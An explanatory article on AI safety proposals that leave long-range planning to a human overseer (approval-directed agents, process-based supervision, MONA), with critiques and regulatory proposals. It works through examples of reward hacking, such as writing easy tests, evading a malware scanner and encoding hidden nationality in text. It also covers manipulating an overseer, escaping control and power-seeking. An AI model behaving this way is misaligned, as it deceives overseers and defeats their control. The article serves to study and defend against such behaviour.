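# Is AI safer when a human overseer does the long-range planning?

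## What it means to leave long-range planning to a human

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that takes many actions in a row to complete a task. Long tasks need a plan, and the agent's designer has to decide where the plan comes from. In one proposal from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, the agent chooses only its next step and a human overseer judges which steps will help in the long run. Researchers have worked on versions of this proposal since 2014, under the names approval-directed agents, process-based supervision and, most recently, MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval ("myopic" means short-sighted).

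*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (Byrnes, 2023) considers a carmaker that wants a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distance. The carmaker hands an agent the whole project, which will take months. Under the usual approach, the agent's training scores depend on results, meaning whether the sensor works and what it costs. The agent decides which suppliers to write to, which designs to drop in week three and when to pay for a test. If dropping certain kinds of designs led to good results in training, the agent does it more often, whether or not anyone understands why it drops them.

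Under the proposal, the agent in week three suggests a single step. In one of Byrnes's examples, it asks to spend $225 on the American safety standard for lasers, reporting that it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The overseer, perhaps an engineer with time to look things up, considers whether the purchase makes sense for the project at this point and rates it. The agent is trained on that rating, and the sensor's eventual price never affects its score. The overseer therefore has to think about how a safety standard bought in week three bears on a sensor due months later.

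| In the lidar project | When the agent plans | When the overseer plans |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The carmaker | The carmaker |
| Who comes up with the next step | The agent | The agent |
| Whose foresight connects the step to the finished sensor | The agent's, learned from past results | The overseer's, by forecast |
| What training rewards | The finished sensor | The overseer's rating of the step |

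### The basic terms

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines an agent as the policy that decides which action to take next, which includes the model and whatever prompting turns its outputs into actions. A task's horizon is the number of sequential decisions needed to finish it. This horizon is a property of the task, so the lidar project has a long one whoever does the work. Training also has a horizon, which is how far ahead outcomes count toward a step's score. Much of the proposal consists of making the training horizon very short while the task's horizon stays long.

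*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as ending wherever the agent receives a reward or a response from its surroundings that it could react to. The designer has a good deal of freedom over the size of a step, which could be a mouse click, a hundred clicks, or an afternoon of reading that ends in an email.

A plan is a series of steps in which the early ones make sense because of the later ones. It need not be written down. In *MONA*, the blog post that accompanies the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah point out that language models learn to predict one word at a time and still produce whole paragraphs, because they imitate text by people who plan.

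The overseer is the person, possibly with tools and helpers, who judges the agent's proposed steps. An outcome reward is a training score based on what happened after the agent acted. Approval is the overseer's rating of how good a step looks for the long run, which the overseer gives before seeing the consequences. Farquhar and colleagues would allow a prediction market or an entire research project to inform a single rating, as long as nobody checks what the action actually led to. Shah, the paper's senior author, loosens this a little in the discussion under the post. For an agent that operates a computer, he would let the overseer see the immediate result of a click, which should prevent some silly mistakes.

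### How an agent learns to plan from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. In a long project, the score may arrive only at the end, and the training algorithm then has to estimate how much each earlier step contributed to it. Researchers call this credit assignment.

The standard method counts, for each step, the reward it earns at once plus the rewards expected later:

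r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count less.

Suppose a lidar project takes 40 steps and the agent is rewarded only at the last one, with 1 if the sensor works and 0 if it fails. At step 3 the agent picks a laser supplier. Over thousands of practice runs, projects with supplier A succeed 60 percent of the time and projects with supplier B 40 percent. With γ at 0.99, a success 37 steps later is worth about 0.69 at step 3, so choosing A is worth about 0.41 and B about 0.28. Training therefore pushes the agent toward A. The agent then behaves as if it had planned ahead, even though nobody told it that laser quality would matter 37 steps later and it may have no explicit reason for the choice.

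The same arithmetic applies if supplier A has a good record because a friendly testing lab passes its faulty sensors, so step 3 still gets credit. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score through behavior the designer would reject if they understood it. It is multi-step because the choice of supplier and the later test have to work together.

Myopic training sets γ to 0, which removes every term after the first, so each step is trained only on its own score. The choice between the suppliers brings no immediate reward either way, so the agent would learn nothing about suppliers from that reward alone. The overseer therefore provides the foresight by rating the suppliers, say 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other, based on what an engineer can find out about them in advance. In MONA, the score for a step is the immediate reward plus this approval. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call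 the overseer's contribution "foresight-via-reward" and the foresight that ordinary training produces "foresight-via-optimization".

Credit assignment in current language-model agents is cruder than the supplier example suggests. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that training runs now span from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Several common methods give every token in a run the same credit, so a wrong move at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct moves after it. Chen and colleagues, who mapped 1,547 papers, also find across them that a single final score becomes less informative for training as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating scores for individual steps.

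Those step scores are easy to confuse with approval because both apply to a single step, but some of the scores are based on the outcome. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, scores each action in a successful run by how necessary it was to the success. If the friendly testing lab was necessary, it gets credit. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such scores for this reason.

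### Three arrangements that people confuse

"The human does the planning" can describe quite different working relationships.

In the most literal arrangement, the human writes the plan and the agent carries out its parts. An engineer divides the lidar project into a survey of components, a cost model and a set of prototypes, and the agent does each piece as specified. Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organization Ought, come close to this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), which argues for building systems from small tasks that a person can understand and check separately. But they also let the system divide the work, on the grounds that splitting up a task is just another task. In that case the engineer reviews a plan that the system wrote.

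Alternatively, the agent proposes each step and the human approves it. Christiano, the researcher behind the 2014 version of the idea, described a problem with this arrangement on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The human can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up any designs that humans can't understand. Requiring approval also doesn't restrict how the agent is trained. An agent trained entirely on outcome rewards can also submit its steps for approval, and those steps may belong to a long plan of its own.

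In MONA itself, by contrast, designers train the agent on human approval and can then let it act alone. In Byrnes's account, auditors freeze a small fraction of the proposed steps, rate them without carrying them out, and update the model on those ratings. The agent can carry out the remaining steps immediately. Human planning shapes the agent's habits through training on the ratings, so the engineer whose judgment shaped the agent may never hear of this particular lidar project.

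The choice of arrangement matters when a step goes wrong. If the agent is about to place a ruinous order for parts, the engineer who signs off on steps can refuse. Nobody can refuse when the agent acts alone, unless the company adds a similar check on top of the training.

### What "short-sighted" can describe

Writers on the subject also use "myopic" for several things, and an agent can be short-sighted in one respect and far-sighted in another.

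In MONA, "myopic" means that the training signal gives a step no credit for rewards at later steps. Shah stresses that this differs from rating the process instead of the outcome, because a designer could collect human ratings for every step and still count later ratings when scoring an earlier step. Unlike myopic training, that method would give the agent a reason to use step 3 to win better ratings at step 30.

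Proposals seem to differ on how much an agent may think before it suggests an action. Byrnes describes an agent that brainstorms for five hours, in a form no human can read, and then proposes to send one email. That is enough time for it to think about the next year. On his reading, Karnofsky's version allows this, provided the agent has no contact with the internet or with people during those hours. Byrnes believes that Stuhlmüller and Byun had something stricter in mind, and they do say they want to limit the amount of computation that humans can't see. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, uses "myopic" to describe an agent's motives. A myopic system wants a good result now and does not care about the future, even hours away. He lists training on approved plans as a separate technique. It is an open question whether training with a one-step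 horizon also produces motives with a one-step horizon, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

Agents also differ in how much authority they have to act. A company can require permission for every purchase, or it can give the agent a credit card to use for a month without asking. That choice is independent of how far ahead the agent thinks and of whether it had myopic training or was trained on year-long outcomes.

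### From Hugh and Arthur to MONA

In his 2014 essay, available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh usually doesn't rate anything himself, and Christiano describes him relaxing on the beach while many Arthurs work. The Hugh whose ratings Arthur estimates can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in an instant, and can have assistants and powerful computers.

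Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, such as a chess program that chooses its moves to win. Arthur instead plays the moves that Hugh would think good, so his choices can be no better than those the weaker of the two would make. Christiano expected to ease this limit by having Hugh judge much smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to explore, and by giving Hugh AI help, an approach now called amplification.

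How Hugh rates actions also matters. Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the right action and 0 to the other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano advises rating an action by whether it was the best choice given what Arthur knew, and penalizing a wrong crossing much more than needless caution. For example, if needless caution were rated 0.995, staying put would have a slightly higher expected rating than driving.

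In 2022 the idea returned as a way of training AI systems. Stuhlmüller and Byun, who credited it mostly to Christiano and the researcher Jonathan Uesato, placed AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. In their example, an outcome-based business adviser learns from the returns on past trades and hires, so it favors actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand. Karnofsky took up process-based training the same year, also drawing on Christiano, and proposed rewarding an AI for a plan that makes sense to people, regardless of how well the plan later works. In the same essay he considers an AI designing a much more cost-efficient solar panel. The AI might issue baffling code and factory instructions and point to its record of success, but Karnofsky wanted it to explain the engineering well enough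 for a human team to finish the job.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published MONA on January 22, 2025. Shah has said that he probably got the idea from Christiano or his blog posts, and that the paper was meant to state it more rigorously and test it. MONA applies the idea to how a designer scores a model during training, rather than to how Arthur chooses while he works, as Christiano's rule does. It leaves open what the trained model will do with its five hours of brainstorming.

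Supporters of leaving long-range planning to a human argue that an agent rewarded only for steps its overseer endorses in advance gains nothing from a long-range plan the overseer cannot follow. They say its plans therefore stay understandable, correctable and tied to human values. Critics reply that such an agent mainly learns to make its steps look good to the overseer, who then either slows the agent down, approves its steps without checking them, or becomes a means for the agent to influence the world.

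## The case for keeping the plan with the overseer

In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and looked like a blunder. AlphaGo won, and after the game the players recognized the move as brilliant. Their confusion did no harm, because the rules of Go determine the winner whether or not anyone understands the moves. Farquhar and colleagues bring up the game because most projects have no such rules. If the lidar agent does something equally baffling and earns an excellent score, it may have found a design that no engineer had considered, or it may have reached a situation in which the score no longer measures what the carmaker wants. The engineers may be unable to tell which has happened, and they may not realize that they need to ask.

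Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by patching. When they notice bad behavior, they change the reward so that it no longer favors that behavior. This doesn't protect them against bad behavior they miss, and supporters of leaving the plan with the overseer want some protection against that.

### Why the plans should stay understandable

In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that people can evaluate to the ground lit by a spotlight. Much safety research aims to widen the beam by giving overseers better tools. MONA instead removes the agent's reason to use strategies that people can't evaluate, without widening the beam.

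This approach assumes that people judge a single action more reliably than a long series of them, and that a hack within a single action usually does less damage. Over many steps, an agent can tamper with a sensor early and benefit from it later, or bring the project into a state that nobody has experience with. David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, said in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025) that in unfamiliar situations people may come to trust the numerical score more than their own understanding. A single step leaves less room for such hacks, and Lindner would choose the largest step size at which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe within one step nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from.

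The overseer doesn't have to recognize a hack to avoid encouraging it. Lindner expects the preparations for a hack to look odd for the task at hand. Suppose the lidar agent starts doing favors for a testing lab. The engineer may not know that the lab will later approve faulty sensors, but she has no reason to rate the favors above ordinary work on the laser, so training does nothing to encourage them.

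How many plans this approach rules out depends on how the overseer rates each step. In the safest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, she imagines finishing the project herself and approves only steps that would help her do so. This rules out any step that only a more capable agent could use. In a looser version, which they expect to be the right choice in many cases, she estimates how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. People can often recognize a good plan they couldn't have devised, so this version allows more strategies, but it still excludes any whose value she can't see.

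Farquhar and colleagues compare this with ordinary monitoring, using the example of an agent that a company trains to earn money with a computer. The agent discovers that it can set up email accounts and send ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. The developers penalize the agent in training whenever a basic scanner detects the malicious code. A capable agent might then learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't seem any more useful to the overseer than leaving it alone, even if she had never thought about compression. That seems right if the scan happens at a later step. If the scanner's penalty counts toward the same step in which the agent compresses the code, the agent still has a reason to compress it.

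Farquhar and colleagues liken training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They intended MONA for much more capable agents, and for special cases in which a developer can't tolerate even rare failures disguised as good behavior.

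### The two objectives

The difference between the two kinds of training comes down to one term. Leaving out some notation, training looks for the action *a* in situation *s* that makes the following as large as possible:

Ordinary training: r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

MONA: rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

In the first line, r is the reward for the action, s′ is the next situation, V(s′) is the discounted later rewards, and E is the average over possible outcomes. In the second line, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval.

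Each line has one term for the present and one for the future. V depends on what actually happens later, including anything the agent does to raise its own score, while approval depends only on what the overseer believes when she gives the rating.

Suppose an agent writes software in two steps. It first writes tests for a program, and a reviewer rates the tests. It then writes the program and earns a score for how many of its own tests the program passes, so thorough tests make a high score harder to get.

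| What the agent writes first | Reviewer's rating of the tests | Later score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Easy tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training without discounting scores the first step by total reward, so the agent learns to write easy tests. Myopic training scores that step only by the reviewer's rating, which is 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.7 for easy ones, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. Slightly discounting future rewards in ordinary training wouldn't help much. With a discount factor γ, easy tests are worth 0.7 + γ and thorough tests 0.8 + 0.6γ, so easy tests earn more whenever γ is above 0.25, and designers normally set it close to 1.

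The reviewer only has to rate easy tests slightly lower than good ones, even if she doesn't know that they are the first half of a hack. If she rated both kinds 0.7, myopic training wouldn't push the agent toward either, and it would keep whatever habit it started with. When Filan pressed him on this case, Lindner agreed that a tie would leave no pressure against the hack, but he expects real overseers to have at least a rough sense that trivial tests are strange, and so to rate good work somewhat higher. At the second step, the agent can still cheat by writing a program that just lists the expected answers, because that hack fits within one step.

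Farquhar and colleagues also prove a general result about what each kind of training gives an agent reason to influence. They use a definition from earlier work on causal diagrams, in which an agent has a control incentive over something if it could get a higher score by controlling that thing directly. To find these incentives, one draws arrows from causes to effects and looks for a path from the agent's action, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts toward the action's score.

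In ordinary training, such paths run from today's action through every later situation to every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive over all of those situations and rewards. In MONA, later rewards still occur, but only the immediate reward and the approval count toward today's action. The agent therefore has a control incentive over the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over later rewards or the later situations that produce them.

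That last item is a large exception, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The lidar agent has no reason to cultivate the testing lab in week three for a test in week thirty, but it does have a reason to write this week's request to get the highest rating from the engineer. The theorem is also about incentives in training, and the trained agent could have aims that the scores never encouraged.

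Supporters think it is worth giving up protection against single-step hacks to remove the incentive for longer ones, and they expect other methods to deal with the single-step hacks. In the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that single-step hacking will more often produce useless behavior than dangerous behavior. The approach then depends on good ratings. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up study, concludes that the main engineering problem is now to build automated approval with enough foresight.

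### Why mistakes should be correctable

When a designer gives an agent a lasting goal, a mistake in the goal can be permanent. An agent whose goal is to make as many cheap sensors as possible will make fewer if someone changes that goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. In his 2014 essay, Christiano called this lock-in, and he thought it could also affect deeper parts of a design, such as how an agent handles uncertainty.

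Arthur, the agent in that essay, has no such goal to protect and takes whichever action has the highest expected rating from Hugh. If Hugh would want Arthur to reason differently, or to answer to a better-informed overseer, then helping with that change gets the highest rating. Nobody has to settle in advance how Arthur should act in an unforeseen situation, because Arthur's choice depends only on what Hugh would think of the options when the situation arises.

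Christiano extended the argument in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes and stay in control. He argues that an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences will turn off when she presses the off button because she prefers that it turn off, so the designer doesn't need a separate mechanism to make the agent indifferent to being shut down.

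The agent doesn't need a detailed picture of human psychology to work out what its overseer wants. It only has to predict that people who press an off button want the machine to stop and don't want it to lie to them. Christiano argues that judging whether a proposed action misleads someone is much easier than thinking up a clever deception, so an agent capable of the deception should be able to predict that the overseer would object. He expects this ability to improve as agents become more capable.

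He contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values and sees her as useful for achieving them. A slight difference in values would make them adversaries. Suppose the agent cares a little more about the price of the sensor than the engineer does, and a little less about eye safety. It then has a reason to bypass her whenever she tries to slow the project for more safety tests. An agent that acts on her present preferences would run the tests, even if its idea of her values was equally imprecise.

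An agent's imprecise idea of what its overseer wants may also improve over time. An agent that knows roughly what she wants also knows that she would like it to understand her better. It should then welcome correction, and if it helps design a new AI system, it should try to make that system more faithful to her as well. Christiano compares the usual picture of AI safety to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal. He thinks building corrigible systems would be more like walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small errors lead back to the path.

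This argument is about an agent that really is motivated by the overseer's preferences. Christiano grants that an agent that learns corrigibility from examples can fail in situations unlike those examples, and he suggests that developers search for such failures during training. In MONA, the finished agent may act alone, so the overseer can correct it only if developers train it on new ratings or add someone with the power to stop it.

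Christiano also expected carelessness to do less damage under approval. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated Arthur's proposals after a glance, Arthur would work half-heartedly, and Hugh would soon notice unless he had been approving actions that hid the problem. If Arthur were far more intelligent than Hugh realized, the main harm would be that much of this intelligence went unused. By contrast, an agent with a badly specified goal would pursue it as energetically as it would a good one, and would have a reason to hide the fault from anyone who might fix it. The argument is most convincing when Hugh's mistakes have no pattern, because if he reliably approves whatever sounds confident, Arthur can learn to sound that way.

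### What ties the agent to human values

When developers train an AI on outcomes, human judgment enters mostly when someone decides how to score the result. Training on approval brings in human judgment at every step the overseer rates. Shah argued in 2020 that this makes errors much less dangerous, because a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe the best available outcome for the agent, while a small error in approval is unlikely to.

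His reasoning is about what an agent does on the way to its goal. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for every berry it collects. A capable enough agent could collect more berries if it had more land and machines and nobody could switch it off. AI safety researchers call such aims convergent instrumental subgoals because they help with almost any goal. The designer never asked for them, but a simple reward for berries makes them worthwhile. An overseer who rates actions would see the agent trying to take over the world to collect more berries and would disapprove.

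Shah gives a real example from a boat-racing video game, where OpenAI researchers trained an agent using the game's points as its reward. The boat learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. Someone rating the boat's actions would have disapproved of the circling. Shah accepts that a person assigning rewards by hand might also have prevented it, but he claims that people are better at saying whether an action is sensible than at choosing numbers for an agent to maximize.

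Alex Turner, another safety researcher, added that a grab for power is harder under approval because several things have to go wrong together. As an illustration, suppose a takeover needs ten visible steps and the overseer has an 80 percent chance of letting each one pass. All ten would pass only about 11 percent of the time. This assumes that her mistakes are independent, but an agent that had misled her at step two might find it easier to mislead her again at step three.

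Ngo, an AI researcher who has criticized myopic training, replied that an overseer who approves whatever she expects to produce berries encourages the same behavior as a reward that counts berries. Shah's answer depends on the overseer considering more than the expected number of berries when she rates an action. He pointed out that people often judge actions by habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and he doubts that they reach this judgment by adding up the consequences.

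Shah also thinks that somebody has to forecast an action's effects. If those effects will take a century to appear, nobody can wait for them before training the agent, so the forecast must come from the agent or from the overseer, perhaps with the agent's help. Shah saw no good way to make sure that an agent's own choices would reflect what people consider good. Ought also listed long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research as work in which outcomes aren't available for training. On such tasks, supervising the process may be the only option as well as the safer one.

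Christiano had a similar reason for preferring to rate actions. An overseer who scores outcomes for a very powerful agent would in principle have to evaluate the entire future of the universe, whereas a person can already judge the next step of an agent with modest abilities. He hoped to start there and make the agent and the overseer more capable together, so that each overseer would have approved its stronger successor.

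### Restricting agents that plan far ahead

The same worry about long-range planning has led to a proposal for regulation. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. The five authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. Their central demand is that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents), and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The quotation appears in CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley center where Cohen and Russell work.

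Cohen explained the proposal in a 2024 interview with Kraus on the Center for AI Policy Podcast. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to do more for a given goal over a long time. The central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning over long horizons. Cohen reasons that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind will be very good at maximizing its reward, and that truly maximizing the reward includes removing anything that might interrupt it, such as people with an off switch.

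Cohen argued that testing can't settle whether an agent would escape human control if it could. A tester would have to give the agent a real opportunity, and the agent might escape. The tester can stage a fake opportunity, but an agent that recognizes the test has every reason to behave well until it is released. He warned that fake tests could work for years, and produce hundreds of papers, without showing how an agent that recognizes them will behave.

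He would therefore write the definition into law and ban agents above a certain capability level. Regulators would estimate that level from lists of dangerous abilities and from the computing power used in training. Systems that purely imitate humans would be exempt, because Cohen doesn't expect them to use their abilities for radically superhuman ends. He accepts that such a law would also stop some harmless agents, and would relax it once researchers could show that an agent was safe. He told Kraus that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but nobody yet knows how to build them.

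The proposal supports part of the case for human planning. Like MONA, it treats the agent's long-range optimization as the source of the danger, and an agent with purely myopic training seems to fall outside Cohen's definition. But this doesn't mean that Cohen would trust an overseer's approval. He told Kraus that chains of AI overseers are not a reliable way to control reinforcement learning agents, because a powerful enough agent could take over the reward system and offer its overseers more than people can.

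Cohen's own design for a short-sighted agent relies on a sealed room. A reinforcement learning agent talks with a person inside the room and tries to maximize only the reward it receives before the conversation ends. When the person presses the button to leave, the conversation ends before the door opens. The agent may accurately predict how its advice will affect the world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. Cohen believes that people could build such a system. However, businesses want agents that can interact quickly with the rest of the economy, and this one can't.

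*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and others, goes further than proposals for short-sighted agents and recommends AI that doesn't act in the world at all. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions, with an explicit measure of its uncertainty. It could help human researchers and serve as a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. *Position* (2025), by the IBM researcher Takayuki Osogami, still focuses on regulating agents, but proposes doing so based on the length of the action sequences they carry out on their own rather than the computing power behind them.

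## The case that the overseer's judgment becomes the target

An agent trained on approval gets better at earning approval. Useful work usually earns it, but so does work that only looks useful, and if two steps get the same rating, training reinforces them equally. Critics expect more capable agents to put more of their skill into looking useful to the overseer.

Suppose the lidar agent is drafting a request for money to test a new laser. The engineer would rate the best honest draft 0.90. One in a thousand possible drafts contains a claim that she finds more convincing than she should, and she would rate such a draft 0.95. An agent that compares ten drafts has about a 1 percent chance of coming across a misleading one, while an agent that compares 5,000 has a more than 99 percent chance. The agent submits the draft it expects her to rate highest, so it can mislead her without intending to.

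A reader of Christiano's 2014 essay imagined an extreme case in which a computer could show a simulated Hugh every action open to Arthur. The highest-rated action might be one whose description brainwashes the simulated Hugh. Yudkowsky's *User maximization* (2016) describes the general problem. If an AI maximizes a quantity that partly depends on a person's response, it can raise that quantity by changing the person. For example, an AI that maximizes the probability of carrying out its user's instructions has a reason to get the user to give easier ones.

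Under MONA, the agent still has this incentive when it seeks approval for its current step. Critics think this can lead to three results, depending on how the overseer handles the agent's proposals.

An overseer who approves only what she has worked through herself limits everything the agent does. Ngo argued in 2020 that she has to predict every mechanism she wants the agent to learn to use, so she has to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. Someone who rewards outcomes needs only to recognize a good one. DeepMind could train AlphaGo with a simple rule for who had won. Ngo thought that rating its moves instead would have delayed the program by years or decades, because people would first have had to understand why the moves were good. Even an email is harder to judge before its results are known. In ordinary training, the engineer can leave the email unscored and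 reward the agent when a good answer arrives.

She may also start to approve steps without checking them. Training selected the agent for making proposals that look good, so nearly all of them do, and an engineer who found nothing wrong with the last two hundred has little reason to read the next one closely. Ngo granted that myopic training forces an overseer to keep watching, which makes her more likely to notice bad behavior she has accidentally encouraged. But she could watch just as closely during ordinary training, and he doubted that anyone would choose myopic training for this reason, given how much work it takes to forecast the results of every action.

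Finally, the agent can influence the world through the engineer. She signs contracts, spends the carmaker's money and briefs colleagues who trust her more than they would trust a program. If the agent has learned to write memos that convince her, those memos shape the decisions that suppliers and colleagues act on. She can still switch the agent off, but she is less likely to want to.

### Turning approval into a reward

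Ngo also argued that the short horizon matters less than it seems to, because a designer can convert any approval ratings into rewards that teach the same behavior over a long horizon. The conversion is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

Here M is the overseer's approval, and a′ is any action available in the next situation, s′. The reward for a step is the overseer's approval of that step minus the discounted approval of the best next step.

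Ordinary training values a step by adding its reward to the discounted value of the best continuation. Nothing follows the last step, so its value is just its approval. One step earlier, the discounted value of the best continuation is γ · max M(s′, a′). The reward subtracts exactly this amount, so the total is again M(s, a). The same cancellation happens at every earlier step, so M is the optimal action value for the reward R. An agent that ordinary training has made perfect at R therefore acts just like one that myopic training has made perfect at M.

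In the earlier example, an agent writes tests and then a program. We assume that the program's scores are the best available at the second step and that γ is 1.

| What the agent writes first | Reviewer's rating | Best score at the second step | Rebuilt reward for the first step | Total over both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |
| Easy tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3 | −0.3 + 1.0 = 0.7 |

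With the original scores, ordinary training favored easy tests by 1.7 to 1.4. With the rebuilt rewards, it favors thorough tests, even though it still counts every reward through the end of the task. Easy tests still raise the later score by 0.4, but they lower the rebuilt first-step reward by the same amount.

Shah saw no reason to convert approval into rewards. Approval already indicates how much each step contributes to the project. The conversion discards that information, and the agent then has to work it out again.

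Turner objected that the equivalence applies even to random behavior. Suppose someone gives every action a random score and the agent always takes the one with the highest score. Ngo's formula produces a reward for which this behavior is optimal, yet nobody would expect it to include a grab for power. Turner concluded that anyone arguing about the dangers of approval has to consider how the overseer arrives at it. This objection holds, so the equivalence alone can't show that approval is as dangerous as the rewards designers normally write.

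Ngo himself said the equivalence holds only if the agent can't interfere with its training. Suppose the agent could write tests that break the scoring program, making it report a score of 5 at the second step. The reviewer finds these tests a little odd and rates them 0.6. The designer doesn't know about the trick and subtracts 0.6, the normal score after thorough tests, which leaves a rebuilt reward of 0 for the first step. The total is then 5, so ordinary training strongly favors the trick. Myopic training still favors thorough tests, which score 0.8 against 0.6 for the trick.

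Ngo didn't think this difference would matter much in practice. With basic precautions, an agent is unlikely to alter its own training by accident, so an agent that did would probably have intended to, and he wanted to prevent that intention. His argument is reasonable for an agent rewriting its training code, but less reassuring for milder interference, such as writing easy tests, which an agent can discover by accident.

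### Where the foresight comes from

The equivalence also holds in reverse. A designer can keep the training myopic and have the reviewer add her forecast of the program's score to her rating of the tests. If her forecast is accurate, she rates thorough tests 1.4 and easy tests 1.7, and the agent learns to write easy tests. Myopic training therefore protects against the hack only if the reviewer's foresight comes from her own view of what makes tests useful, rather than from the score that the agent will eventually get.

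Farquhar and colleagues produced this failure on purpose. In their experiment, an agent rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. They built the data so that knowing the nationality improves the score. In one version, they gave each rewritten application to a second model, which they had stopped training, and rated the rewrite by how well that model's loan decision scored. The agent's training was still myopic, but it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and the second model's decisions came to depend on it.

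They also rank methods of producing approval by expected safety. The safest methods rely on the overseer's own understanding of how a step will help. If she relies on a prediction market instead, traders may notice that a summary hides the applicant's nationality, correctly forecast a high score and have no reason to tell her. She could also finish the task herself in a simulator and use her own result as the rating, but the agent might then learn to nudge her into completing a hack without realizing it. If the agent finishes the task in the simulator, the incentives are close to those of ordinary training, except that the agent can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. In the least safe method, the overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real world and bases her approval on the final reward, which is equivalent to ordinary training.

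Shah had once proposed a method near the bottom of that ranking. The overseer would watch a whole run and then rate each action separately, which would make her job easier. Ngo replied that this would bring back the incentive to manipulate her. If the agent's first ten steps lead her to believe that the eleventh situation is wonderful, she will rate all ten highly, just as if a large reward at the end had reinforced them. He called this method "semi-myopia" and thought it might be worth exploring because it makes the agent easier to train, though it also leaves the overseer more open to manipulation.

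Even when the overseer rates an agent's actions without seeing their results, as in MONA, her ratings can encourage the agent to think about those results. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of an agent that adds features to a company's software. A programmer rates each feature by guessing how many new users it will attract, and the agent learns to simulate the feature's release and count the users. The post concludes that myopic training has made the agent optimize for long-term user growth. This goes a little too far, because the agent's forecasts help it only where they match the programmer's guesses, so its target is those guesses, including their errors. If the agent foresees that a dull feature will attract a million users and the programmer doesn't, training gives it no reason to propose that feature.

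### The novel and the dilemma

Ngo's main example is an agent that learns through myopic training to write bestselling novels. It submits one paragraph at a time, on the assumption that no single paragraph can manipulate the reader. The agent plans paragraphs that together would make a good novel and also work as propaganda for AI. The overseer sees only the opening, but to judge how promising it is, she has to predict the paragraphs that follow, so she imagines the propaganda. It sways her a little, she rates the opening slightly higher, and training reinforces the agent's tendency to plan manipulation.

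The overseer might try to predict that propaganda is coming without working out what it will say. Ngo replied that the propaganda could help the book sell, so she has to analyze it closely enough to know how it affects readers. She also can't just avoid whatever would manipulate her. If she could recognize it in advance, she could penalize it in ordinary training too, and myopic training would have no advantage.

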